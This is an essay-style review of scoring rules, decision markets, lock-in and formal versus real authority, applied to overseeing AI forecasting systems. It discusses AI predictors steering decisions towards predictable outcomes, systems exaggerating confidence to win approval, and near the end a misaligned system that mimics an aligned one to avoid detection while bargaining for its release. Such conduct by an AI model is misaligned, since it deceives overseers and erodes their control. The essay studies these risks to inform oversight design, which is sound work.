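She could make it even cheaper by using one black ball in a thousand, but she would then have to multiply his penalty on beans by a thousand. Suppose a penalty of 1 is worth £100, and he honestly gives beans a 10 per cent chance of doing well. If she draws the black ball and the beans do well, his squared error is 0.81, so he owes her £1,620 with twenty balls or £81,000 with a thousand. His average loss is the same in both cases, but few forecasters would sign the second contract.

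If she pays rewards instead of deducting penalties, she can owe the large sum herself. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, note that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, mentions that when the predictor is an AI system in training, smaller probabilities also increase the amount of training data it needs, because the unlikely actions rarely come up.

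### Decision markets

The grower might prefer to consult many forecasters at once. In one common kind of prediction market, anyone may change the current forecast, and the market pays each trader according to how much their change improved the forecast. A decision market collects forecasts this way for every action being considered, and the decision-maker then chooses based on the final forecasts. Robin Hanson, who proposed the idea in 1999, suggested running a separate market for each action and cancelling the trades in the markets for actions not taken.

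Chen and colleagues show how this can go wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast is a two-thirds chance that solar will make a profit and a two-fifths chance that wind will. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If he corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar trades, and he earns nothing. So he corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance. This lie leads the company to invest in solar, which he thinks is the worse investment, and to pay him for correcting the solar forecast, which he expects to earn him 2/9 on average.

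Choosing at random isn't enough to prevent this. Chen and Kash tried a rule that picks each action with probability proportional to its forecast, together with the scoring rule that makes a single expert honest. Suppose the market's forecasts for two actions are 80 and 70 per cent, and a trader who agrees with both arrives. He does best by moving both to 75, which erases the information about which action is better.

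Dividing each payment by the probability of the chosen action gives each trader the same incentives as if every action had its own market and all of them paid out. This holds for a trader who thinks only about his present forecast. If he plans to trade again, he may gain by misleading the others and correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that people can also trade securities in such a market, with the same expected payoffs as under the scoring rule, although their actual payoffs may differ.

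### Why she would rather not draw

Once the grower has the forecast, she has no reason to draw from the bag. If the forecaster has been honest, she knows that barley has a 50 per cent chance and beans only 10, so the draw can only hurt her, and she would rather plant barley.

But the scheme fails if he expects her always to plant the favourite and divide his penalty by 0.95. His penalty is then about 0.26 if he reports honestly and about 0.09 if he says 5 per cent for barley. Chen and colleagues concede that the requirement to risk actions one has learned are undesirable is "possibly noncredible". Hudson doubts that people can often commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and adds that they may not know the exact probabilities of their own actions.

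He can be deterred from lying without being certain that she will draw. Suppose he thinks she may skip the draw and plant the favourite, but will still divide his penalty as announced. He then gains by saying 5 per cent for barley only if he thinks she is less than about 45 per cent likely to draw. A better lie would be to put both crops at about 25 per cent, with beans very slightly ahead. He will be deterred from that lie only if he thinks she is at least 63 per cent likely to draw.

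As Chen and colleagues point out, the decision-maker doesn't need to fix her odds of choosing each crop in advance. She can read the forecasts first, provided that she then gives every crop some chance and divides by the odds she actually used. If a crop looks hopeless, she can give it a very small chance, but not zero.

If the forecaster doubts her, she could leave the bag with the contractor who sows her field and go abroad before the forecast arrives. Or she might rely on her reputation, if she expects to need honest forecasts for many years and the forecaster can find out whether she drew from the bag. Without anything like this, she is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine. She already has her honest forecast, so a causal decision theorist would plant the barley.

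The decision-maker wouldn't normally wrong the forecaster by skipping the draw. If he has been honest, skipping it reduces his expected penalty from 0.34 to about 0.26. If she promised him the draw, he could complain that she broke her word, but hardly that she harmed him. She needs the commitment for her own sake, because without it he has no reason to tell her the truth.

### Asking for a recommendation

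She can avoid the draw if she gives the forecaster a share in the result. She always plants the crop he rates most likely to succeed and penalises his squared error on it, but also pays him a bonus of 1 if it succeeds. If he is honest about barley, he expects 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. If he gets her to plant beans, he expects 0.1 − 0.09, or 0.01. In general, if the planted crop has a chance p of success and he reports it honestly, he expects p − p(1 − p), or p². He therefore wants her to plant the crop with the best chance and to know what that chance is.

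This is Othman and Sandholm's own solution, put in terms of a bonus. It gives him a strict incentive to be honest only about the crop she plants. He could say that beans have a 40 per cent chance instead of 10 without losing any of his bonus, because barley would still be ahead. They call such a rule quasi-strictly proper. It may be enough for a grower who only wants to choose well, and she has no temptation to depart from it, because if he has been honest, she wants to plant the favourite anyway. She still has to pay him as agreed, but a court can enforce a payment much more easily than a draw from a bag.

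In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that "cannot or does not want to commit" to choosing at random. The firm asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome, and then follows the recommendation. They show that any payment scheme that makes honesty the expert's best policy amounts to giving or selling him shares in the result. If the firm offers shares at rising prices, he buys until the next one costs more than he thinks it is worth, which reveals how much he expects the project to bring in. In the grower's scheme, an expert who forecasts 50 per cent in effect buys one share for 0.25, and it pays 1 if the barley succeeds.

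The firm can even keep some of its own information private. The expert then recommends an action for each thing the firm might observe. For example, the forecaster could tell the grower to plant barley if her low ground has drained by April and beans if it hasn't.

The drawback is that she can't pay for much detail. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation and a forecast of what she will privately observe, such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. If a crop can only succeed or fail, she can work out its chance of success from its expected value, so she loses nothing. But suppose a crop can earn 0, 50 or 100. One that nearly always earns 50 can have the same expected value as one that is equally likely to earn 0 or 100. A grower with rent to pay would like to know which she is planting, but her adviser has no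 positive reason to tell her. If she paid him extra for getting such details right, he would again have a reason to recommend whatever was easiest to predict.

The decision-maker must also be able to state what she wants in a form that someone can measure and pay for. This is simple for farm profits, but Hudson objects that it is often difficult elsewhere, and that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what she values or her ability to report it honestly.

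The bonus also does not carry over to a market. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, which Chen and Kash repeat, a trader thinks that one action has an 80 per cent chance of success and a second has a 75 per cent chance, while the market's forecasts are 80 and 30. If he raises the second forecast to 75, the decision-maker picks the first action and he earns nothing. If he raises it to 81, she picks the second action and pays him for improving the forecast, even though he has exaggerated it. Later traders who share his beliefs gain nothing by correcting it. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their scheme to several experts, but it must not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

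### Paying for the predictor's own stake

All this assumes that the forecaster doesn't care what she plants, apart from its effect on his pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park unless rain is likely, in which case she will hire a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which pays the expert an amount that, added to whatever he gets from the decision, makes an honest forecast his best option.

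A commitment could help the grower if the forecaster earns a commission on barley seed. With the earnings assumed at the beginning, she should plant barley if the chance of a dry summer is above about 55.6 per cent. Suppose he thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and his commission is worth 0.1 in the same units as his penalty. If he says 56 per cent, she plants barley and he gets the commission, while his expected penalty rises by only 0.06², or 0.0036. If she commits to taking 0.1 off his fee whenever she plants barley, the commission no longer affects what he says.

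To do this she has to know how big the commission is. If it is really worth 0.12, he still gains 0.02 when she plants barley, so he would shade his forecast by up to 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. She can reduce the distortion by increasing his penalties. If they were all ten times as large, he would shade his forecast by at most about 4 points. Boutilier derives general limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision-maker will lose as a result.

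This method requires little commitment about the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know beforehand how she will use his forecast, as long as he can check afterwards what she planted. But it solves a different problem from the one about the two crops, because the summer will be dry or wet whatever she plants, so she can always check his forecast. If she instead asked him how likely each crop was to succeed, he would still have the old reason to steer her towards beans, even with his commission cancelled.

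### Forecasting a proxy

The two-crop problem arises because the grower sees how only one crop turns out. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters on a proxy that she will observe whatever she does.

Suppose she privately sends off a soil sample to be tested for each crop. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations use signals that are favourable two times in three for an action that would succeed and one time in three for one that would fail, and her tests might be about that good. She asks the forecaster how likely each test is to come back favourable. If a crop has a chance p of success, the answer is

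p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = (1 + p)/3

So he should say 50 per cent for barley and about 37 per cent for beans. She can work out his actual estimates from these figures, take account of her own results, and plant the better crop without any draw. His penalty will be the same whichever she plants, so he gains nothing by misleading her.

The decision-maker needs a test that gives some information about how the crops will do and whose errors are independent of the forecaster's. Even then, scoring him on the test gives him less reason to be careful than scoring him on the crop itself. If he misstates a crop's chance of success by 30 percentage points, his forecast of the test is off by only 10, and the extra penalty is a ninth as large. She can multiply the penalties to compensate, but then he bears more risk.

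The scheme doesn't free her from commitment entirely either. Only she sees the test results, so she could misreport them to increase his penalty. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that she reports them truthfully.

If she has no test of her own, they suggest giving one forecaster a share of her profits in return for his private information, and scoring the others on how well they predict that information. Or she could ask two forecasters for their information and reward them for agreeing. She would need a record of their answers to similar questions to penalise those who agree without looking at the evidence. These versions fail if the forecasters collude. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, which used the basic version, the agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model that had all the agents' information.

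### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson considers AI systems that people might use only to make predictions. If such a system optimizes for accuracy, it has the same incentive as the forecaster to steer people towards whatever is most predictable, and some of those outcomes could be very bad. To prevent this, Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the resulting scores always add up to zero.

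Suppose the grower hires a second forecaster who has the same beliefs as the first. She takes the higher of their two forecasts for each crop and plants the crop with the highest resulting forecast. Each forecaster's penalty is his own squared error minus his rival's.

If both forecasters are honest, she plants barley and each expects to lose nothing. If both say 5 per cent for barley, she plants beans and each still expects to lose nothing, but either could do better by telling the truth. She would then plant barley, and he would expect a squared error of 0.25 against his rival's 0.4525, a gain of 0.2025. If one of them instead exaggerates, saying 60 per cent for beans while the other is honest, she plants beans and he expects to lose 0.25.

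Neither predictor gains by getting the decision-maker to plant a crop that is easier to predict, because that makes his rival's job easier by the same amount. Hudson proves that when no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the action she likes best and all the predictors forecast its outcome honestly. She doesn't have to tell anybody what she values, as she would if she were handing out shares. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result. The bonus for a successful crop is not a counterexample, since it treats success and failure differently.

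The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Two forecasters with different rainfall records don't know them, and Hudson leaves that case for later work. As with the bonus, the predictors have no strict reason to be honest about actions the decision-maker doesn't take. But there is a limit to how inaccurate they can be, because if one forecaster is very wrong about beans, his rival may be able to profit by getting the decision-maker to plant them.

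The decision-maker still has to make some commitment here too. If one forecaster says 50 per cent for barley and the other says 5, she is supposed to act on the 50 and ignore the 5, though she may well want to average them. Hudson shows that averaging also works with two predictors, at least for someone who maximises expected value. With three or more, averaging needs something extra, such as a small chance of leaving one predictor out. Another of Hudson's rules makes predictors strictly honest about every action. Under this rule, the decision-maker takes an action they disagree about if there is one, and otherwise takes the best. But two real forecasters will nearly always differ by a point or two about something, so she would end up planting crops because the forecasters disagreed about them.

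A decision-maker can also combine competition between predictors with choosing her action at random. Hudson shows that she then needs to randomise only among the actions she would be willing to take at random if she knew the truth, and that the predictors will be strictly honest about all of those. A hospital could randomise between two treatments that look about equally good, without having to give anyone a third that looks lethal.

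Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a network could improve its score by influencing the choice. Without competition, the networks soon became less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the simulated user stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. It worked best when the two competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same network, and in that case it worked better than removing the reward for manipulation. The information those versions had differed only in a limited sense, so the experiment is weak evidence about separate systems that have learned different things.

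## How does dependence on a predictor limit an overseer's choices?

A decision-maker who distrusts her forecaster can change how he is paid or dismiss him, as long as she can manage without him. Suppose the farmers in a valley run their reservoir through a cooperative, which decides every day how far to open the sluices. Its staff forecast the river from gauges and old records, and their forecasts are worth 70 a year to the farms. A company offers a forecasting system that would be worth 100. The cooperative should pay at most 30 a year for it, since at any higher price it would do better with its own staff.

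The cooperative buys the system for 20. Over the next few years the hydrologists leave, nobody mends the gauges, and what remains of the old method is worth only 20. When the contract comes up for renewal, the cooperative would be better off paying anything up to 80 than going without. That limit has risen by 50 because the cooperative let its own method decline, not because the system improved.

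Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once one party has adapted to another, leaving is expensive, so the other party can demand better terms. The cooperative has no new obligation to the company. It can refuse to renew, and should if the company asks for 85. But refusing at 75, which would once have been obviously right, would now cost it money.

A cooperative that expected this would pay to keep its gauges working. If the company could always charge the most the cooperative would pay, the cooperative would be left with 20 a year without its old method and 70 with it, so maintaining the method would be worth up to 50 a year. If they split the gains from each deal equally, the price would be 40 without the method and 15 with it, so maintaining it would be worth up to 25 a year. A long fixed-price contract would also help, but only against price increases.

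Dependence affects more than the price. Even if the system were free, the cooperative would at first have stopped using it once its value fell below 70, but now it would keep using it until its value fell below 20. This matters most for an overseer, meaning a person or body entitled to check, correct or stop another agent. The cooperative's manager can still switch the system off, but doing so for a year now costs the farms 80, up from 30.

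This kind of lock-in can be reversed, though not quickly enough to help if the river is rising this week. If rebuilding the old method costs 120 and the company is charging 80, the cooperative gains 50 a year by rebuilding and recovers the cost in under two and a half years.

### Formal and real authority

The manager may lose control of the sluices even if nobody raises the price. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. (Neither is authority in Raz's sense, since having real authority doesn't mean that anyone has a duty to obey.)

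"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a superior and a subordinate who face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Each can try to find out what all the projects would yield. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because a project she picked blindly might be a disaster. In that case he has real authority over the choice, although she keeps formal authority.

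Let B be what her favourite project is worth to her, E the chance that she becomes informed, and e the chance that he does. His favourite is worth a fraction α of B to her on average, so α measures how far their aims agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Raising E from 0 to 1 would therefore gain her B(1 − αe). If B is 100, he is informed half the time and α is 0.6, checking everything would gain her 70. If he is informed 95 per cent of the time and α is 0.9, it would gain her only 14.5. The better informed and better disposed he is, the less reason she has to check. A superior can lose control by responding sensibly to a good subordinate, even if she is neither lazy nor deceived.

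Aghion and Tirole think this loss of control also has an advantage, because a subordinate whose superior rarely overrules him has more reason to find things out. Suppose the superior succeeds in checking with probability E, and the subordinate is informed with probability 1 − E. She gets 100 from her preferred project and nothing otherwise, and α is the chance that his preferred project is also hers. If α is 0.9, she can expect 90 if she never checks and 72.5 if she succeeds in checking half the time. If α is 0.6, she can expect 60 and 65. She therefore does better by leaving him alone only if their aims are close enough.

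That advantage probably doesn't carry over to a forecasting system that has finished its training, because the system won't become better informed when the manager checks less. If it is informed 90 per cent of the time whatever she does, and α is 0.9, she can expect 81 without checking and 90.5 if she checks enough to be informed half the time. The only benefit of checking less is the effort she saves.

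The subordinate may also have reason to keep his superior ignorant. Suppose he has early information that would make it easier for her to investigate. On Aghion and Tirole's account, he gains by sharing it only if the benefit he would get from her favourite project, as a fraction of the benefit he would get from his own, exceeds his chance of becoming informed. A subordinate who is likely to become informed and whose aims differ from hers therefore withholds the information. He would be more willing to share it if she could not overrule him.

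In this model, an uninformed superior is always sensible to approve her subordinate's favourite project, because it never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that this changes if one of the plausible projects would harm her. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules that project out. The manager might not be able to say which release of water is best, but she can still demand readings showing that the proposed release won't flood the village downstream, though this works only if she can check them.

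Sometimes a superior lets a subordinate go ahead but keeps the power to stop him later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Suppose a manager loses 50 by stopping a release halfway. She will stop it if her own plan would have been worth 80 more, but not if it would have been worth only 20 more. Lock-in increases the loss from stopping. If that loss reaches 90, she will not stop the release in either case, even though she still has the power to do so.

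### A promise not to overrule

Aghion and Tirole allow a superior to give up formal authority by an irrevocable contract, but Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that she can't. In their model, she can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she can delegate only by informally promising not to interfere. The promise has to be self-enforcing, meaning that she must have reason to keep it when the time comes. *Hands Off! How Organizational Design Can Make Delegation Credible* similarly calls delegation credible when it is rational for managers not to overrule their employees and everybody knows this.

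A model in Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, shows why she might want to make the promise. A firm's headquarters must choose the capacity of a new product line, and only the regional manager knows the local conditions. Say that the right capacity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that he always wants 0.05 more than headquarters does. (In the model the conflict varies with demand, but a fixed conflict is simpler.)

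If headquarters listens to its adviser and then does what it thinks best, he has reason to exaggerate, so it can't take his figures at face value. In the most informative equilibrium, he can convey only whether conditions are poor, middling or good, and headquarters' average squared error is about 0.016. If headquarters instead promises to grant whatever he asks for up to 0.95, he asks for what he wants. Headquarters then usually grants 0.05 more than it would like, but its average squared error falls to about 0.0023. Jain and Roy observe that capping an adviser's discretion works well when the conflict of interest is small.

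Now he asks for 0.5. Headquarters can work out that the right capacity is 0.45, and giving him that would reduce its squared error by 0.0025. But he would then stop asking for what he wants, and the error on each later request would rise by about 0.0136. So the promise can enforce itself as long as headquarters expects more such requests. If this is known to be the last request, the promise can't enforce itself, and he will exaggerate. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that what a boss knows affects decisions partly by changing how tempted she is to break such promises.

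Lock-in can make a superior's promise not to overrule her adviser more credible. If she has no other source of information and would lose a great deal if he stopped cooperating, she is unlikely to overrule him. But she would be just as unlikely to overrule him if his advice got worse.

### How much discretion to keep

When a decision-maker promises to follow a rule, the other party can exploit that promise. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) considers how far she should commit herself if she fears the worst possible outcome.

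One of his examples is an audit company that scores banks from 0 to 1. The company wants to score sound banks high and unsound ones low, so its payoff is the score if the bank is sound and 1 minus the score if it isn't. Each bank knows whether it is sound. It wants a high score either way, but it dislikes risk and values a score at its square root. If 40 per cent of banks are sound and the company learns nothing, it does best to give every bank 0, for an average payoff of 0.6.

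The company can do better by committing to a rule. A bank that says it is sound gets a one-in-three chance of a score of 1 and otherwise gets 0. A bank that says it is unsound gets a score of 1/9 for certain. Both answers are worth 1/3 to the bank, so it loses nothing by telling the truth. If all banks tell the truth, the company gets about 0.667.

But they may just as well lie. If their answers have nothing to do with the truth, the company gets between 0.533 and 0.578, less than it would get by not asking. Iakovlev proves that full commitment can never guarantee the company more than it would get without any communication. Keeping all its discretion can't guarantee it more than that either.

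It can do better with partial commitment. The company announces a rule, and chance decides whether the rule or a human auditor handles each bank. Let the auditor give 1 only when she is sure that the bank is sound, 0 only when she is sure that it isn't, and something in between when she is unsure. Suppose the rule handles half the cases, and gives 0 to banks that say they are sound and 1 to those that say they are unsound. (To keep the arithmetic simple, these banks don't mind risk.)

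Any pattern of reporting in which banks give both answers must be fully informative. All banks want the same thing, so they will give both answers only if both leave them equally well off. A bank that says "sound" loses a full point when the rule decides. The auditor must therefore make up that point when she decides, by giving 1 to banks that say they are sound and 0 to the others. She does that only if she is sure that the first group is sound and the second is not, and so only if the banks are telling the truth.

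The drawback is that the rule gives every bank it handles exactly the wrong score. This drawback shrinks as the rule handles more cases. At 90 per cent of cases, the rule needs to favour banks that say they are unsound by only about 0.11, and at 99 per cent by about 0.01. It can then use the information almost as freely as if it had no such task, for instance by offering risk-averse banks lotteries like the one above.

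Iakovlev concludes that full automation is never best for someone worried about the worst case, although she can leave as small a share of cases to people as she likes. Here lots determine who decides, whereas the grower in the previous section drew lots to give every crop some chance of being planted.

The guarantee may still be modest. In another example, a health insurer faces three equally common kinds of applicant. It can expect a payoff of about 0.21 if it asks them nothing and 0.27 if it commits fully and they all cooperate. The most it can guarantee is about 0.23, and to get that it must ask only whether the applicant is of the safest kind. Offering more answers would give applicants more ways to mislead it.

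Three of the assumptions matter a great deal for oversight:

- Lying costs the agent nothing, and he cares only about what the decision-maker does.
- He never gives the same answer in every case. Iakovlev accepts that none of these mechanisms can rule that out, and cites evidence that people tend to avoid it. That is little comfort if the agent is an AI system whose training might well favour one answer.
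- The person who decides the remaining cases interprets the reports correctly and acts on her own judgement. One who approves whatever is put in front of her gives nobody a reason to be informative.

### When approval depends on confidence

A predictor often does lose something by lying, at least if it is a system trained to be accurate. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), an agent asks for permission to act and reports how likely the action is to succeed. It loses something if the report is inaccurate, as under the scoring rules of the previous section, and gains something if it gets permission. Boutilier would cancel the incentive to get permission with a payment, but Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the overseer can only decide which reports to approve.

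The cooperative's system might ask to open the sluices by itself. Suppose a successful release is worth 10, a failed one is worth nothing, and leaving the decision to the staff is worth 4. The manager should then let the system act if the chance of success is above 0.4. The system's penalty for a false report is the square of the exaggeration, and permission is worth 0.09 to it in the same units. It therefore gains from exaggerating by up to 0.3 to get permission, because 0.3² is 0.09.

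If she approves every report of at least 0.4, the system will claim 0.4 for any release whose real chance is between 0.1 and 0.4. If she sets the bar at 0.7, only releases with a real chance of 0.4 or more are worth exaggerating that far:

| Real chance of success | With the bar at 0.4 | With the bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | reports 0.05, refused | reports 0.05, refused |
| 0.2 | reports 0.4, approved | reports 0.2, refused |
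| 0.5 | reports 0.5, approved | reports 0.7, approved |
| 0.8 | reports 0.8, approved | reports 0.8, approved |

With the higher bar, which Lovén and Tarkoma call the reserve, she approves exactly the releases she would have approved if she had known the real chances. She doesn't have to know how common good and bad releases are. But the bar achieves this by making the system misreport every chance between 0.4 and 0.7 as 0.7.

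She could try to avoid this by approving each request with a probability equal to the reported chance of success. The system would then overstate every chance by 4.5 percentage points, which she could subtract to recover the true figure. But she would also approve a release with a 20 per cent chance of success about a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best approval rule is never a straight line, and that any other shape gives the system a reason to misreport. An overseer who chooses the best rule therefore causes the misreporting.

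The rule can raise the chance of approval gradually rather than in a sudden jump. In this example, the chance can rise steadily from zero at 0.55 to one at 0.7, and the rule still sorts every release correctly. If the chance rises a little more slowly, she makes some mistakes, but the loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

Even when the manager's rule sorts requests reliably, the system's reports can mislead other people who use them. The village downstream might use the reports to decide when to move its livestock, but a report of 0.7 could mean any chance from 0.4 to 0.7, and no correction will tell the villagers which. If the manager could charge the system 0.09 whenever she approved a request, it would have no reason to exaggerate. Everyone would then get honest reports, though her own decisions would be no better. Lovén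 and Tarkoma point out that an agent can't be charged in this way if it has no budget and somebody else has fixed its training.

They also note that the model covers only a single decision with two possible outcomes, and that the overseer has to know how much the agent's training rewards permission compared with accuracy. That may be hard to find out. If permission is worth 0.16 to the system rather than 0.09, it will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and a bar of 0.7 will let through releases with a chance of success as low as 30 per cent. If permission is worth 0.04, she will refuse good releases with a chance between 0.4 and 0.5. If it is worth more than 0.36, no bar works, because the system will report 1 even for some releases she ought to refuse. All she can do then is approve reports of 1 some of the time, to make permission less valuable.

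### People who oversee AI systems

These models assume that the overseer uses her judgement whenever she has reason to, but people who work with automated systems often go along with a system's output even when there is good evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that this bias can make a human checkpoint ceremonial, and that the person at the checkpoint may take the blame for outcomes they could not really control. It adds that giving people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved how well they and the system perform together.

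An overseer can lose some control even without any bias. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI decision support, and argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still approve every decision. If the cooperative's system offers the manager three release plans each morning, she can choose freely among them but may never learn that there was a better fourth plan.

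Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This roughly fits Aghion and Tirole's model, since people have less reason to check something they trust. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they thought, and it can't show whether their confidence was justified.

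There is more direct evidence that people lose the skill they would need to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. But if the AI caused most of it, these doctors were in the cooperative's position after only a few months, even though nobody had dismantled their old method and they had only used it less.

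Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, termed "automation bias" in the Act. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

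These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has delayed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and some parts of the water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

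Article 14 calls for an overseer to understand a system as well as have the right to override it, and that understanding makes her better able to use the right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, says that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval without scrutiny offers little protection. Article 14 addresses information and competence, and gives the overseer the means to refuse. But it doesn't require anyone to maintain a working alternative to the system. The cooperative's manager could comply fully with the article, know that the forecasts had become poor, and still leave the system on because the farms would lose more without it.

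### Binding rules or discretion

An overseer can respond to all this by binding herself, for example by fixing the approval bar in advance, which protects her from making a series of reasonable exceptions. Suppose the cooperative's system, perhaps after a change in its training, honestly reports a 50 per cent chance of success. If the bar is 70 per cent, the manager is supposed to refuse, although she would rather approve, since anything above 40 per cent is good enough. If she approves anyway, and further training rewards the system for whatever gets approved, it will soon report 50 per cent for releases with a real chance of 20 per cent.

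Rules can also keep a manager checking. She has less reason to check a system as it improves, so if she decides each morning whether to check that day's forecast, she will probably check less every year. She will then be slow to notice if the system gets worse. If a rule makes her investigate one release in twenty, chosen at random, she will keep collecting evidence about the system even when she no longer feels the need.

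The case for discretion is that whoever wrote the rule may have been wrong, since the 0.7 threshold depends on an estimate of what the system's training rewards. A rule can also omit something important in a particular case, such as a child's boat below the sluice. If Iakovlev is right, an agent also has less reason to be informative when it knows a rule will decide every case than when a person sometimes decides.

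How much discretion an overseer should allow also depends on how far the adviser's aims differ from its own. In Jain and Roy's model, a headquarters that can commit to a rule gains little from learning about a small conflict, because the cap already deals with it. It most needs to know when the conflict is large, because it should then take discretion away from the adviser.

I think the manager should commit herself more firmly on approvals than on refusals. She could commit to never approving a report below 0.7, but remain free to refuse any release for reasons unrelated to the report, like the boat. She would lose little by keeping that freedom. If she refuses one in ten of the requests that meet the threshold, permission is worth a tenth less to the system, and it will exaggerate by up to about 0.285 instead of 0.3. Besides the releases she refuses, she loses only those with a chance between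 0.4 and 0.415, which are hardly worth having.

But her freedom to refuse will be of little use if the farms can't do without the system. The cooperative could switch it off one day a month and forecast the river with its own gauges. At the original values, twelve such days would cost the farms about 1 a year in worse forecasts, plus the wages of the people who still know how to read the gauges.

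## Is an AI system bound when people act on a forecast of its conduct?

When the cooperative's manager lets the forecasting system open the sluices by itself, she relies both on its forecasts of the river and on a forecast that the system will keep behaving as it did in trials. It could later behave differently. AI developers take the same risk on a larger scale when they give a system more freedom because they expect it to behave well or keep a bargain.

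The forecast alone doesn't seem to bind the system. If engineers predicted its behaviour from test results, the system doesn't owe the manager that behaviour, just as Kant didn't owe his neighbours a walk. If the system itself assured her that it would never drain the reservoir below the halfway mark, it invited her to rely on it, and a person who did that would usually owe her something. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can owe anyone anything. But for the developer of a very powerful system, it is more urgent to know whether the system would have any reason to keep its word.

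### The hitchhiker at a higher price

Suppose a company has built a system that is indifferent to people and could become a superintelligence, far better than humans at nearly everything. For now, the company can shut it down. The system offers to give people half of everything it later gains if the company releases it.

The system is in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, who needs a lift now and can pay only when he no longer needs it. The company is the driver and has to forecast whether the system will pay. Once the system is free, nobody can punish it for keeping everything, so it will pay nothing if it follows causal or evidential decision theory. A functional decision theorist pays the driver, so some people have hoped that a superintelligence that reasoned this way would pay the company too.

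Soares, who defends functional decision theory, thinks they have misunderstood it. The theory tells agents to get as much as they can of what they want, not to be cooperative. If somebody has filled both of Newcomb's boxes without trying to predict anything, a functional decision theorist takes both. Similarly, if the company would have released the system even if it had been going to keep everything, the system gains nothing by paying.

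The condition under which it is worth being disposed to pay the driver, (r1 − r0)/r1 > c/B, applies here too. B is what the system gains by being free, and c is the share it promised. The company releases a system that would pay with probability r1 and one that would not with probability r0. If c is half of B, r1 must be more than twice r0. Some invented figures show how the share depends on the company's judgement:

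| Chance of releasing a system that would pay | Chance of releasing one that would not | Paying is worthwhile only for a share below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | nothing |
| 60% | 50% | about 17% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 6% | 90% |

Soares expects the real figures to look like the first row. A company that doesn't understand how the system works might guess that it has a 50% chance of handing over half of everything. People would then get a quarter on average, which may be more than they would get from a rival's system. But by this reasoning the company would release every system that looked the same, including all those that would keep everything. The company might also release the system just because its rivals were close behind.

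The company would need to do more than tell friendly systems from hostile ones. A hostile system's decision to pay would depend on whether the company could have predicted that this particular system would cheat. The two probabilities therefore have to compare systems that differ only in whether they would pay.

A system that would pay has a reason to show it, but one that wouldn't has a reason to imitate it. *Friend or Foe* (2025) formally models delegation to an AI system whose aims are unknown. In the model, a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims conflict with its designer's, similarly imitates an aligned one. It sends the same messages equally often, but in different circumstances. For example, if an aligned system would call seven in ten releases of water safe, the misaligned one would also call seven in ten safe, but not the same seven. Someone who could only count the messages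 could not tell the two systems apart.

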